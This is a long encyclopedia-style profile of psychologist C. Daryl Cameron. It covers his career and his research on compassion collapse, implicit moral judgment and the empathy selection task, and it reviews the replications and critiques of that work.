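# C. Daryl Cameron: career and research on empathy

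## Who is Daryl Cameron, and what does he do at Penn State?

C. Daryl Cameron is a social psychologist at Penn State who studies when and why people choose to feel empathy. He is an associate professor in the psychology department, where he runs the Empathy and Moral Psychology Lab, and he directs the Consortium on Moral Decision-Making, a network of researchers from many disciplines. His early work examined people's indifference to mass suffering. He later studied the mental effort that empathy takes, and in recent years he has also studied AI empathy, meaning text from an AI system that reads as empathic, whether or not the system feels anything.

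Public debates about chatbots and politics have made this work topical. More people now use chatbots for companionship. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published in October, Cameron and his doctoral student Joshua Wenger discussed a study Wenger led, in which participants rated AI-written empathic responses above human ones but still preferred to receive empathy from a person. On the political side, Cameron wrote an essay for *Scientific American* on empathy and democracy just after the 2024 US presidential election. Two years later, in the Social Science Research Institute's *'Expanding Empathy' series to explore morality, empathy and future research*, he said the subject matters more as people debate "whether empathy is a sign of strength or weakness".

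### What the word covers

Cameron uses "empathy" as an umbrella term for experience sharing, perspective-taking and compassion. If a friend has just lost her job, experience sharing means feeling some of her dejection. Perspective-taking means working out how the loss looks to her (perhaps she worries more about the rent than about her pride). Compassion, or empathic concern, means feeling warm concern for her and wanting to make things better. According to the Social Science Research Institute's *Empathy* news page, Cameron explained empathy in these terms on a public-radio podcast in September 2025, and added that people can learn it and that it sometimes leads to burnout.

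A person can experience one part of empathy without another. A skilled interrogator may understand exactly how things look to a suspect but feel no concern for him. A parent can comfort a child who is afraid of a spider without feeling any of the fear.

Some researchers do not count compassion as part of empathy. *Nature can suffer, too* (2026), a study of empathy with ecosystems, uses "empathy" to mean only experience sharing and perspective-taking. In his influential framework, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson called sympathetic and tender feelings toward a sufferer "empathic concern". The paper acknowledges this framework but classes those feelings as compassion, which it treats as separate from empathy.

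Even the ordinary dictionary definition of empathy, the ability to understand and share another's feelings, is unclear. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the protocol for a review of research, asks whether "share" means that the listener must feel sad or only know that the other person is sad. The answer affects whether machines can be called empathetic, because, according to the protocol, AI cannot literally feel emotions as humans do. The protocol also quotes the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik, who complained in 1935 that the concept had "come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing". People outside research disagree about the word as well, and an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) suggests that speakers could often be clearer by avoiding it.

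In September 2026, Cameron and fourteen other researchers published "What We Talk About When We Talk About Empathy" in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. The paper proposes a vocabulary for empathy that different disciplines could share. The Consortium on Moral Decision-Making's *Events* page describes it as a "many-labs" paper for practitioners as well as researchers. The contributors include the psychologists Mark Davis and Stephanie Preston, the philosopher Heidi Maibom and the literary scholar Suzanne Keen, so the disagreement they set out to manage about what empathy means is partly between fields.

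Davis expects the lexicon to make research more transparent and less confusing. The organizers invited Brett Murphy of Texas A&M University–San Antonio to discuss the paper at a public panel. Murphy wants the conversation to include people's responses to good news, joy and pride too. Cameron's work has dealt mostly with suffering.

With a common vocabulary, readers can check whether two studies measured the same thing, though it cannot settle which meaning of "empathy" is right. This check is useful for Cameron's publications because findings about empathy may not hold for compassion. He led a 2019 paper on whether people avoid empathy because it is mentally demanding, and his former student Julian Scheffer led a 2022 paper on whether people avoid compassion.

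### Education, posts and collaborators

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Cameron earned a BA in psychology and philosophy at the College of William and Mary in 2006, with high honors in psychology and a prize for the best philosophy essay. He then earned an MA (2009) and a PhD (2013) in social psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, with a concentration in quantitative psychology, which deals with measurement and statistical models.

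His publications reflect both sides of this training. One of his first papers, from 2010, tested whether different theories of unconscious racial bias change people's moral judgments, and the philosopher Joshua Knobe was a co-author. On the statistical side, he later used multinomial models, which estimate from patterns of responses how likely each of several mental processes is to have produced them. In his profile at Penn State's Prevention Research Center, Cameron traces his interest in working across disciplines to his student years among psychologists and philosophers.

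His main collaborator at Chapel Hill was Keith Payne, a social psychologist who studies implicit bias and other reactions that people do not fully control. Payne co-authored all seven journal articles that Cameron published from 2010 to 2013. One, from 2011, is about insensitivity to mass suffering. Another, from 2012, is about how holding back compassion affects people's view of their own morality.

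In 2013 Cameron held a summer postdoctoral fellowship at Duke University's Kenan Institute for Ethics, and he was also a fellow and visiting assistant professor at Stanford University's Center for Compassion and Altruism Research and Education. He was later one of six editors of *The Oxford Handbook of Compassion Science* (2017). His first regular faculty post was as an assistant professor at the University of Iowa, from 2013 to 2016. He moved to Penn State at the same rank in 2016 and became an associate professor in 2021, a rank he still held in November 2026.

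During his Iowa years, he began working with Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who studies self-control and mental effort. In 2015 they and the psychologist William Cunningham published an opinion piece in *The New York Times*, "Empathy Is Actually a Choice". By May 2024 Cameron and Inzlicht had written eight journal articles together, most of them with students or other colleagues. They include reports of the experiments on empathy and effort, and a short defense of empathic AI. Payne also co-wrote one of the eight, a 2017 paper on measuring moral judgment.

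### Grants and awards

Cameron was principal investigator on two outside grants, totaling a little over $770,000, that reflect a change in his research. The US National Science Foundation gave $336,382 for 2015 to 2020 to study the collapse of compassion, the finding that people can feel less for many victims than for one. The Templeton Foundation, a private charity, gave $335,042 for 2018 to 2023 and added $100,242 in January 2021. That project had a practical aim, which was to use people's own motives to produce lasting choices in favor of empathy. Cameron's co-investigator on it was the psychologist David DeSteno.

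In 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT made chatbots widely known, Penn State's Center for Socially Responsible AI gave Cameron and the engineer Alan Wagner $25,000 to study the moral psychology of how people interact with technology. More recently, he has held a university fellowship for faculty who want to learn AI methods. He is using it to study whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can help people empathize.

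In 2012, while Cameron was a graduate student, the International Society for Justice Research gave him its Morton Deutsch Award for best article. Penn State later gave his 2019 paper on avoiding empathy its Roy C. Buck Award for the best paper in the social sciences. In 2022 he received an early-career award from the Society for Affective Science (affective science is the study of emotion). He became an associate editor of the journal *Emotion* in 2023, and a fellowship from the James McKeen Cattell Fund funded a full sabbatical in 2023–24. He is also a fellow of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

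### The Empathy and Moral Psychology Lab

The Empathy and Moral Psychology Lab studies how emotion and motivation shape empathy and moral decisions. Its members examine what people feel toward others and why they do or don't want to feel it. They use methods from research on emotion and on how people think about one another, and they take some of their questions from moral philosophy.

Cameron's studies include an unusually wide range of people. The Rock Ethics Institute's *C. Daryl Cameron* profile lists students, adults from the community, voters, patients and physicians, and Penn State's *Daryl Cameron* page adds people in prison. Physicians see people in pain every day, so comparing them with other adults may show whether such work is associated with a different response to pain. Studying patients with brain injuries can show which abilities depend on a particular region. In a 2018 study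 with the neuropsychologist Daniel Tranel and others, Cameron found that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, was associated with impaired moral judgment, both spontaneous and deliberate.

The targets of empathy also vary across studies, and include other people, animals, robots and language models. For example, the psychologist Janet Swim led a 2023 paper with Cameron on how stereotypes about an animal's warmth and competence affect whether people choose to empathize with it.

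Some of the work uses implicit measures, which infer a person's reaction from speed or errors instead of asking them to report it. These tests are useful in empathy research because most people want to appear kind and can answer a questionnaire accordingly. Other studies are not about empathy. In 2018, Victoria Spring, then a doctoral student, wrote with Cameron and the psychologist Mina Cikara on the benefits of moral outrage, which psychologists had often treated as destructive. Scheffer led research on political stereotypes about who is compassionate.

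Spring and Scheffer both started with Cameron at Iowa and completed their doctorates at Penn State. Spring then took a postdoctoral position at New York University. Scheffer took one at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving to a tenure-track job at the University of Western Ontario. Two more students finished in 2024. Stephen Anderson, who studied the role of the self and of creativity in empathy, left for a marketing research company. Eliana Hadjiandreou, who joined as a research assistant in 2016 before her doctorate, is now a postdoctoral researcher in the CASCog Lab at the University of Texas at Austin. Desmond Ong, who heads that lab, also works on empathy and technology.

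Cameron's postdoctoral researchers came from more than one field. Daniel Lim took a tenure-track post at Adelphi University. Martina Orlandi, a philosopher, is now at Trent University in Canada and still writes with Cameron. More than seventy undergraduates worked in the lab at its two universities between 2013 and 2024. The Consortium on Moral Decision-Making's *Members* page lists Wenger and Faruk Yalçin, two of the doctoral students who arrived in 2023.

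### The Rock Ethics Institute and the Consortium

Cameron also works at the Rock Ethics Institute, Penn State's center for research and teaching on ethics. He joined as a research associate in 2016 and has been a senior research associate since 2021. From 2017 to 2022 the institute gave him $80,000 to run an initiative on moral agency and moral development. He also designed an undergraduate course, "Knowing Right from Wrong", with a philosopher and a sociologist, and all three of their departments list it.

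In 2023 he began a three-year term as a Sherwin Early Career Professor. The Rock Ethics Institute reserves this title for early-career faculty who bring ethics into their research, teaching and service in new ways, and the appointment includes support for research and teaching.

It is unclear whether Penn State has renewed his term. His institute profile lists the dates 2023–26, while university news items from October and November 2026 call him a Sherwin professor without giving dates. The Rock Ethics Institute's *Sherwin Early Career Professorships* page also lists a professor for 2025–28, but this does not show that anyone has succeeded Cameron, since the two terms overlap and two people also held the title at the same time from 2020 to 2023.

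Cameron's organizing at the institute led to the Consortium on Moral Decision-Making, which is meant to get people who study morality with different methods to meet regularly and plan projects together. More than 25 researchers came to a first trial meeting in March 2023, and the consortium officially started later that year. Members come from psychology, philosophy, nursing, history, hospitality management and agricultural engineering. Several Penn State units contributed $52,250 for 2023–24. The Social Science Research Institute, which supports collaboration between departments, added a grant of $50,000 a year that Cameron shared with Andrew High, a communication scholar.

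By June 2026 the Consortium on Moral Decision-Making (2026) had held five conferences, two on AI and the others on moral psychology, political divisions and moral boundaries. It had also awarded $30,000 in seed grants to 20 research teams, an average of $1,500 each. The anthropologists David Puts and Sojung Baek used one of the grants to study empathy and ovarian hormones, and Baek led a second project on empathy and social ties among women in Bangladesh. Cameron also does outreach as director. In 2025 he and three Penn State colleagues attended a conference at Wilton Park, in England, on whether empathy can counter polarization and extremism.

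Cameron started Expanding Empathy, a public speaker series, in 2019, before the consortium that now hosts it existed. It opened with lectures by three psychologists, Michael Poulin, Kurt Gray and Sara Konrath. The series moved to Zoom the following spring because of the pandemic, and Cameron added a panel on empathy during COVID-19. In 2022 he began putting psychologists and philosophers on the same panel; Molly Crockett, who studies moral emotion, appeared with the philosopher Kathryn Norlock.

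The series is now in its eighth year, and Cameron organized the 2026 program with Paige Amormino, a postdoctoral fellow at Penn State. It opened on November 4 with a lecture by Mohammad Atari, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on how culture and history shape moral beliefs. The lecture was the first in the series to be held in person since 2020. The organizers planned a public conversation for the evening after the lecture, in a State College taphouse, with Atari, the anthropologist Anne Pisor and the psychologist Sean Laurent. Laurent explained the choice of topic by saying that Western researchers developed many theories of morality and tested them on Western samples, so nobody can yet be sure how widely those theories apply. The program also includes the panel on the empathy lexicon and, on December 7, a discussion among early-career researchers about where the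 field should go.

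## Why do people feel less when more people suffer?

Cameron began studying the collapse of compassion in his master's thesis, which he and his supervisor, Payne, published as *Escaping Affect* (2011). In experiments, people have often reported no more feeling for a group than for one person, and sometimes less, even though most people predict that a disaster would upset them more if it had more victims. In 2005, for example, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people felt less compassion for eight victims than for one, even when they could identify all eight.

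Researchers use the term both when feeling falls as the number of victims grows and when it fails to rise. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues use "compassion fade" for a fall in helping as well as in feeling. Feeling and helping do not always fall together, so it matters which one a study measured.

Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the capacity account, which Slovic has defended, emotions respond strongly to individuals and weakly to large numbers. According to the regulation account, which Cameron and Payne proposed, people could feel a great deal for a crowd of victims, but they suppress the feeling because they expect it to cost them money or overwhelm them. Charities have to work around a fixed limit if the capacity account is right, but if people are regulating their emotions, Cameron told the Stanford Social Innovation Review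 (2015), "we can try to get people to decide differently what they want to feel".

### The 2011 experiments

Cameron and Payne first checked that people see a group as more expensive to help than one person. They gave 61 students information about the war in Darfur, Sudan, along with the pictures, names and ages of either one child or eight. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the cost of helping at 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

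In Experiment 1, 120 students saw the same material. Half expected only to rate their feelings later, and the other half also expected to report how much they would donate. They then answered nine questions about compassion, such as how sympathetic and warm they felt. Students who did not expect a donation request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Among those who did expect one, average compassion was slightly higher for one child, but the difference was not significant. The effect of the number of children depended on whether students expected a request (p = .03, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 3% of the time if there were no real effect). Expecting a request lowered compassion for eight children but made no detectable difference to compassion for one.

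Cameron and Payne also measured three other possible causes: how distant the children seemed, whether students thought helping was someone else's responsibility, and whether they thought their help would make a difference. None of these changed with the number of children or with the request.

If the collapse happens because people hold their feelings down, it should be largest among those who are good at doing so. In Experiment 2, 60 students who expected a donation request looked at one, four or eight children for a minute. They moved a slider whenever they became more or less upset, then completed a questionnaire about how well they control their emotions. Skilled regulators were less upset when they saw more children (p = .001), but the number of children made no significant difference among poor regulators (p = .24).

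The slider also recorded that ratings for one child climbed over time while ratings for the group stayed fairly low. If people had felt a surge of emotion for the group and then suppressed it, the group's ratings would have started high and fallen. Cameron and Payne concluded that people had prevented the feeling from developing.

Skill at controlling emotion may go along with other traits, so in Experiment 3 Cameron and Payne told half of 112 students to stay detached and feel nothing, and the other half to let themselves feel whatever came. All expected a donation request. In the detached group, students' distress grew over the minute for one child but not for eight. In the other group, it grew at a similar pace in both cases.

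Cameron and Payne then pooled the three experiments. Students felt more for one child than for eight in the conditions where the regulation account predicts a collapse, with an average effect size of 0.79, close to what psychologists call large. In the other conditions, the difference was practically zero (−0.08). This pattern favors the regulation account. If large numbers simply failed to arouse emotion, the collapse should not depend on a request for money, a person's skill or instructions.

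The evidence has weak points, though. In Experiment 1, students who expected a request did not feel significantly less for eight children than for one, so there was no clear collapse. In Experiment 3, the instruction to stay detached did not significantly lower distress about eight children when Cameron and Payne tested that difference alone (p = .32). The samples were also small, and all the participants were students at the same university.

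### Replications and rival evidence

Eleven years later, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, including Slovic, repeated Experiment 1 online in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), with 1,177 Americans, almost ten times the original sample. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them to expect a request, and expecting one did not significantly change the effect of number (p = .91). This result is a problem for both accounts, since they try to explain a collapse that did not occur in this study.

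The replication also exposed a problem with the method. About 67% of people who had read that they would report a donation expected to be asked for money, but so did 59% of those who had read nothing about donating. Pictures of suffering children look like charity advertisements, which may be why so many in the second group expected a request. Cameron and Payne's compassion scale also included a question about whether it was appropriate to give money.

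Hagman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by grouping participants by what they said they had expected. Those who expected a request felt more compassion, not less, and they still felt more for eight children than for one. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because compassionate people may be quicker to think about giving. The team did not repeat Experiments 2 and 3, and acknowledged that its results do not invalidate the whole regulation account.

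The collapse is less certain than it seemed in 2011. *Helping one or helping many* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped larger groups less, but that group size had no significant effect on empathic concern (compassion). People expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would have less impact. Cameron and Payne had found no such change in perceived impact, but with 120 students they could easily have missed one. The fall in helping may therefore be due more to discouragement than to suppressed compassion.

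Even the fall in helping does not always appear. When researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, the number of sick children affected neither feelings nor willingness to donate. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, of the related finding that people give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones.

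Studies of real donations also give mixed results. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, concluded that online donations contradict the idea that people give less to groups. On the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, a photo of one person may work best when donors see a single request, but photos of five or six people may do better when donors compare several campaigns, according to ERNOP's *How does the number of people in a photo impact fundraising success* (2025).

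Brain imaging gives the capacity account some support. Ye, Heldmann and colleagues scanned 21 people while they listened to news stories (*Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, 2020). A frontal region associated with perspective-taking responded more to stories about one person than to stories about many, even when the events were emotionally neutral. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler scanned 25 people in Britain as they read about threats to between one and tens of thousands of lives (*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 2026). Activity in many brain regions fell as the number rose when the victims were in Britain, but tended to be highest for medium-sized groups when the victims were abroad.

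Neither team asked for donations during the scans, so participants had little financial reason to hold back their feelings, though they could still have done so to avoid distress. A weaker brain response also doesn't necessarily mean less compassion, and Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's participants later rated headlines about more people as more upsetting.

The regulation account is still a plausible part of the explanation, but Experiment 1 is no longer good evidence for it. Ezra Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues pointed out in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013) that the rival accounts can both be true. People may have a limited capacity to feel for large groups and also avoid using all of it.

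### What it costs to suppress compassion

People sometimes suppress compassion for a single person, for example when they walk past a beggar. In *The cost of callousness* (2012), Cameron and Payne tested whether this affects how people see their own morality. They showed participants images chosen to arouse compassion. One group held back compassion, another held back distress, and a third felt whatever came naturally. Everyone then reported how central morality was to their identity and how strongly they believed that people should always follow moral rules.

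Only the people who had held back compassion showed a trade-off between the two answers. The more central they considered morality to who they were, the more they tended to accept that people could break moral rules. Cameron and Payne attributed this to dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A person who has just suppressed compassion may find it hard to believe both "I am a moral person" and "moral rules have no exceptions", and so weaken one of them. The effort of controlling an emotion cannot explain the trade-off, because the people who held back distress did not show it.

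The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral*, reported that people "lose a bit of their commitment to morality". This slightly overstates the result, because Cameron and Payne found a trade-off in which people could keep either belief by relaxing the other.

In 2016 Cameron and Payne published a paper with the psychologist Lasana Harris about emotional exhaustion, another reason people avoid empathy. They argued that when people expect caring about someone from a stigmatized group to be exhausting, they are motivated to dehumanize that person, or see them as having less of a human mind. It is easier to ignore someone who seems to think and feel very little. On this view, dehumanization can result from the wish to avoid empathy as well as reduce empathy. The John Templeton Foundation applies the same idea to disasters,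 where the thought of so many victims can make empathy seem too demanding and lead people to see the sufferers as not fully human.

### Measuring snap reactions

Most of these studies asked people to report their own feelings, but Cameron also developed implicit measures. In *Implicit moral evaluations* (2017), Cameron, Payne and colleagues used a test that shows two words in quick succession. People judge whether the second word names something morally wrong, and try to ignore the first. If "murder" comes first, they may mistakenly judge something harmless, such as "baking", to be wrong.

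The researchers could not tell from error counts alone why people made errors, so they used a multinomial model with three parts. Intentional judgment is the chance that a person answers correctly based on the second word. Unintentional judgment is the chance that the first word determines the answer when intentional judgment fails. Response bias is the tendency to answer "wrong" when neither word determines the answer.

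In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose intentional judgment succeeds on 60 of every 100 trials. On the other 40, the first word has a 25% chance of determining the answer, so it decides 10 of them. On the remaining 30, the person guesses, answering "wrong" half the time. The totals are as follows.

| First word | Second word | "Wrong" answers per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong act | Wrong act | 60 + 10 + 15 = 85 |
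| Harmless | Wrong act | 60 + 15 = 75 |
| Wrong act | Harmless | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 15 |

Researchers see only the totals and calculate the percentages from them. When the first word is harmless, changing the second from harmless to wrong raises the total from 15 to 75, so intentional judgment is 60%. When the second word is harmless, changing the first from harmless to wrong raises the total from 15 to 25. Those 10 extra answers come from the 40 trials on which intentional judgment failed, so unintentional judgment is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Real data are noisier, so a computer finds the values that fit them best.

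In the experiments, people with less time to answer showed weaker intentional judgment, but their unintentional judgment did not fall. Words for moral wrongs had a stronger unintended influence than words that were merely negative. In the last experiment, Cameron and colleagues found that people who had voted for an amendment against gay marriage showed stronger unintentional judgment when the first words referred to gay marriage.

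Cameron, Spring and the psychologist Andrew Todd published a similar test of empathy for pain in 2017. People judged whether one experience was painful while trying to ignore another that came just before it. Time pressure again reduced only the intentional part. The unintentional part was stronger when people imagined themselves in the other person's situation. But the test measures judgments about pain, and someone can recognize that an injury hurts without sharing the feeling or caring about the victim.

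In the 2018 study with Tranel, the researchers gave the moral test to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They also tested healthy people and, because any brain injury might make the task harder, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients with ventromedial damage had weaker unintentional reactions to moral wrongs but not to other unpleasant things, so the impairment in their spontaneous judgment was specific to morality.

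### Do these models assume what they measure?

One objection to these models is that they assume the processes they are supposed to measure. A model that includes "unintentional judgment" will produce a number for it. But the data can still contradict the model. In the example above, the model requires the first word to have the same effect whichever second word follows. The totals meet this requirement, because 85 − 75 equals 25 − 15. If the third total were 35 instead of 25, no set of values would fit all four totals.

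A good fit does not prove the model is right, though. Suppose the first word acts before intentional judgment instead of after it. The same four totals then give 10% for unintentional judgment and 67% for intentional judgment (60 of the remaining 90 trials), and the fit is still perfect. The researchers have to choose the order of the processes, and in this example their choice changes the estimate of unintentional judgment from 25% to 10%.

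The best reply to the objection is to test the estimates against other evidence. Time pressure should impair deliberate judgment, and it lowered the intentional estimate. That estimate was also associated with a brain signal that reflects control over behavior. Unintentional judgment about moral wrongs was weaker in people with more psychopathic tendencies and stronger in people prone to guilt. These results make the labels more credible, but do not show that the mind works through exactly these steps.

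It can also be hard to establish that a reaction is unintended. Cameron co-wrote a 2013 paper, led by Payne, on another implicit measure, in which people see a picture and then rate an unfamiliar symbol. Their feelings about the picture tend to affect the rating. The team found effects of similar size to those in the standard version when people could skip trials on which they thought the picture would influence them, which suggested that the influence was unintended. FORRT's *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure* lists a failed replication from 2022, in which the effect was significantly larger in the standard version than when people could skip trials.

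## Do people avoid empathy because it takes effort?

In most of their studies of the collapse of compassion, Cameron and Payne led people to expect a request for money, which gave them a reason to hold back. Cameron then asked whether people would avoid empathy even if it required only mental effort. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson, Inzlicht and three colleagues reported eleven studies that used a new experiment, the empathy selection task. They focused on experience sharing, which many psychologists had assumed takes little effort.

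### One trial of the task

In the first study, a participant sees two decks of cards on a screen, one marked "Feel" and the other "Describe". Whichever she picks, a photograph of a child refugee appears. If she picked "Feel", she has to try to feel what the child is feeling and write a sentence about the child's experiences and feelings. If she picked "Describe", she has to look at the child's outward appearance and write a sentence giving the child's age and gender. She cannot submit either sentence until ten seconds have passed, so picking the easier deck saves her little time. She makes this choice 40 times.

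A participant's score is the share of trials on which she picked empathy. Someone with no preference would score about 50%, and Cameron and colleagues interpret a lower score as a wish to avoid empathizing. They compare this avoidance to keeping away from a person collecting for charity, or changing the channel when an appeal comes on. Nobody asks the participant for help or money during the task. They adapted the design from an earlier test of whether people avoid demanding mental work.

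The score records a decision that comes before any feeling, so it does not show how much a person felt after picking "Feel", or whether someone who picked "Describe" felt for the child anyway.

### The 2019 results

Across the eleven studies, 1,204 online participants chose empathy on 35.5% of trials. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2% with each further trial, or by roughly half over 40 trials.

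People might have been avoiding something other than empathy, such as a harder writing exercise, so the researchers varied the tasks assigned to the decks.

| Empathy option | Alternative | Empathy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Share a child refugee's feelings | Note the child's age and gender | 33% with labeled decks, 26% with unlabeled ones |
| Share an angry person's feelings and describe them in three words | Describe the person's expression in three words | 41% |
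| Judge how a picture makes someone else feel | Judge how it makes you feel | 30% and 34% in two studies |
| Empathize with a child refugee for 10 seconds | Empathize for 3 seconds | 38% |

The second comparison is the best matched of the first three, because both decks asked for three words about emotion. People still avoided empathy, but less than in the first two studies, where they may have chosen "Describe" partly because it is easy to write down a child's age and gender. In the last comparison, both options asked for empathy, so the task itself cannot explain the preference. But the shorter option also seems to have ended the trial sooner, which would appeal to an online worker in a hurry.

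In three studies, some of the photographs showed happy faces, and participants avoided sharing happiness about as much as anger or sadness, so they were not simply avoiding distress.

After the task, participants rated both decks on questions from a NASA workload scale. On average, they found empathy harder and more unpleasant, and felt they had done it less well. Those who rated it as more effortful chose it less, but the correlation was modest (−.23). Feeling successful at empathy correlated more strongly with choosing it (.39). Cameron and colleagues treat effort, unpleasantness and a sense of failure as related "cognitive costs", and acknowledge that they cannot yet separate dislike of effort from worry about getting another person's feelings wrong. Because participants gave these ratings after choosing, some may have been justifying their choices.

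The strongest evidence that people avoid empathy because they find it difficult comes from two studies with false feedback. During practice, the researchers told some participants that they had been accurate on every empathy trial and were better at empathy than 95% of people, but only average at describing. They told the others the reverse. Participants told they were good at empathy chose the empathy deck 48% of the time in one study and 51% in the other, compared with 22% and 33% for the rest. Being told they were good at empathy also made it seem less effortful.

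This shows that confidence affects the choice, but not how much of the change came from confidence in empathy, because the feedback also changed how good people thought they were at describing. Without a group that received no feedback, the two effects are hard to separate. Even people who believed they had a rare talent for empathy showed no preference for it.

### Strangers, loved ones and animals

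Amanda Ferguson, a co-author of the 2019 paper, then led a study with Cameron and Inzlicht on what would make people choose empathy more often. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* (2020) reports seven experiments with 1,348 participants. People chose empathy more often when the researchers paid them to, and when they could empathize with someone familiar whom they liked. Telling them that empathy reflected on their moral character and reputation had no detectable effect, though the researchers thought their message may have been too weak.

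Participants also felt more capable of empathizing with a loved one than with a stranger, which fits the feedback results. In *When does empathy feel good* (2021), the same three psychologists suggested that sharing in the emotional lives of friends and family gives people practice at taking their perspective, and so builds confidence. Love and obligation also differ between the two cases, so the comparison cannot show that confidence explains all of the difference.

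In *Empathy choice in physicians and non-physicians* (2020), Cameron and Inzlicht found the two groups more alike than different, both in how often they chose empathy and in how they judged its benefits and drawbacks. This doesn't support the idea that medical work makes people more willing to empathize or more detached, although the study could have missed a small difference.

Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht next studied compassion and found that people often avoided it too, though some might expect it to be more pleasant than sharing someone's pain. "These choices track with felt cognitive costs," Cameron said in Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, adding that it may feel easier to have compassion for family.

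Cameron also led a 2022 paper, with Swim and others, in which people could empathize with animals as well as humans. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) report in *To empathize with a group or an individual?* that people again tended to avoid empathy, even though the faces had neutral expressions. In one experiment, participants had to choose between empathizing with a human and with an animal. That differs from choosing whether to empathize at all, because even someone glad to empathize with both had to turn one down.

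### Empathy, or any demanding instruction?

Ferguson and Inzlicht, two of the task's developers, warned in *Reliability of the empathy selection task* (2022) that some or even most of the variation in people's scores might reflect a general dislike of effort. A person could consistently pick "Describe" because it is easy, without having any view about empathy.

Ferguson and Inzlicht tested 89 people twice, two weeks apart. Scores were fairly stable, with a reliability of about .66 (1 would mean perfect agreement), but a stable score could reflect a stable dislike of work. In the first session, online participants chose empathy 32% of the time and students in a laboratory 43%. The two groups reported similar levels of empathic concern on a questionnaire, so Ferguson and Inzlicht thought the online workers were probably saving effort to finish more paid jobs. They also had to drop 24 of the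 82 students they had recruited, because these students failed simple questions about the instructions and so may not have known they were choosing between empathy and detachment.

Moche and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and ran an independent test with 296 Americans. Participants chose empathy 34% of the time when the photographs showed one person, very close to the 2019 average, but 53% of the time when they showed a group, a barely statistically significant preference for empathy (p = .047).

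The ratings help explain why. On a five-point scale, the effort of empathizing was about the same for one person (3.56) as for a group (3.46), but the effort of describing rose from 2.74 to 3.30, so describing lost most of its advantage. Empathizing was still harder, though, so effort alone does not explain why people slightly preferred it with groups. Participants' sense of how well they did fits that preference better. They thought they did better at describing when they saw one person, but about equally well at both tasks when they saw a group. The group photographs also showed whole bodies and a wider range of expressions, which may also have mattered.

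Based on this study, the 35.5% figure is not a fixed measure of how much people dislike empathy. The result also conflicts with the collapse of compassion, but the people in these photographs did not appear to be in need.

Two recent studies of patients with brain damage and comparison groups found no reliable link between effort and choice. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), participants did two versions of the task, and their ratings of effort, unpleasantness and success did not predict their choices in either. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026) reports that healthy participants rated sharing feelings as more effortful than describing (3.23 against 2.35), but effort was not significantly linked to choice in any of its three groups. These results are weak evidence against the effort account because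 the samples were small. The amygdala study had 20 to 24 people per group, while Cameron and colleagues calculated in 2019 that they needed 193 to detect a correlation of .20 reliably.

Other researchers have also found that people avoid empathy for single strangers. It is less certain that they avoid it because it takes effort. People seem to choose the option they feel they are better at, and effort is probably only part of the reason they feel that way.

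### Outside the laboratory

In daily life, people rarely look at photographs of strangers they know nothing about. In a supplementary study to the 2019 paper, Cameron and colleagues used short written stories instead. Participants chose empathy more often than detachment and also felt they were better at it. Context may make empathy easier, or just more interesting.

In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* (2021), Depow, Francis and Inzlicht asked 246 American adults about their experiences during the day. Participants reported about nine opportunities to empathize per day. They mostly empathized with people very close to them, and they empathized with positive emotions three times as often as with negative ones. According to DailyGood, they gave or received empathy on about 88% of the occasions they reported.

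The survey and the laboratory studies measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The survey recorded only the opportunities to empathize that people noticed. Someone who crossed the street to avoid a beggar might not have reported one, and the card task is meant to detect that kind of avoidance. Many of the opportunities in the survey also involved friends and relatives, and the laboratory studies predict that people avoid empathy less with them. In The American Scholar's *I Feel Your Pain (or Not)*, Inzlicht himself warned against reading too much into choices people make at a single moment in arbitrary conditions.

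### The theory of motivated empathy

Motivated empathy is the view that people raise or lower their empathy according to the drawbacks and benefits they expect from it. The psychologist Jamil Zaki developed an influential version of this view before the card experiments. Cameron, Scheffer, Hadjiandreou and Anderson presented their own version in a 2022 chapter, "Motivated Empathic Choices".

The basic idea is a comparison. A person chooses empathy when

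benefits of empathy − costs of empathy > benefits of the alternative − costs of the alternative.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to call a friend whose father has died. The call may upset him, and he may worry that he will misread her, but he is fond of her and wants to be a good friend. With the same capacity for empathy, he may put off the call if the alternative is a film he wants to see, but make it if the alternative is his tax return.

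In one of the 2019 studies, Cameron and colleagues offered participants an imaginary $2 for an empathy trial and adjusted the payment for a describing trial until the two seemed equally attractive. On average this happened at $1.61, so participants wanted an extra 39 cents to empathize rather than describe. Those who wanted a larger extra payment also chose empathy less often in the card task.

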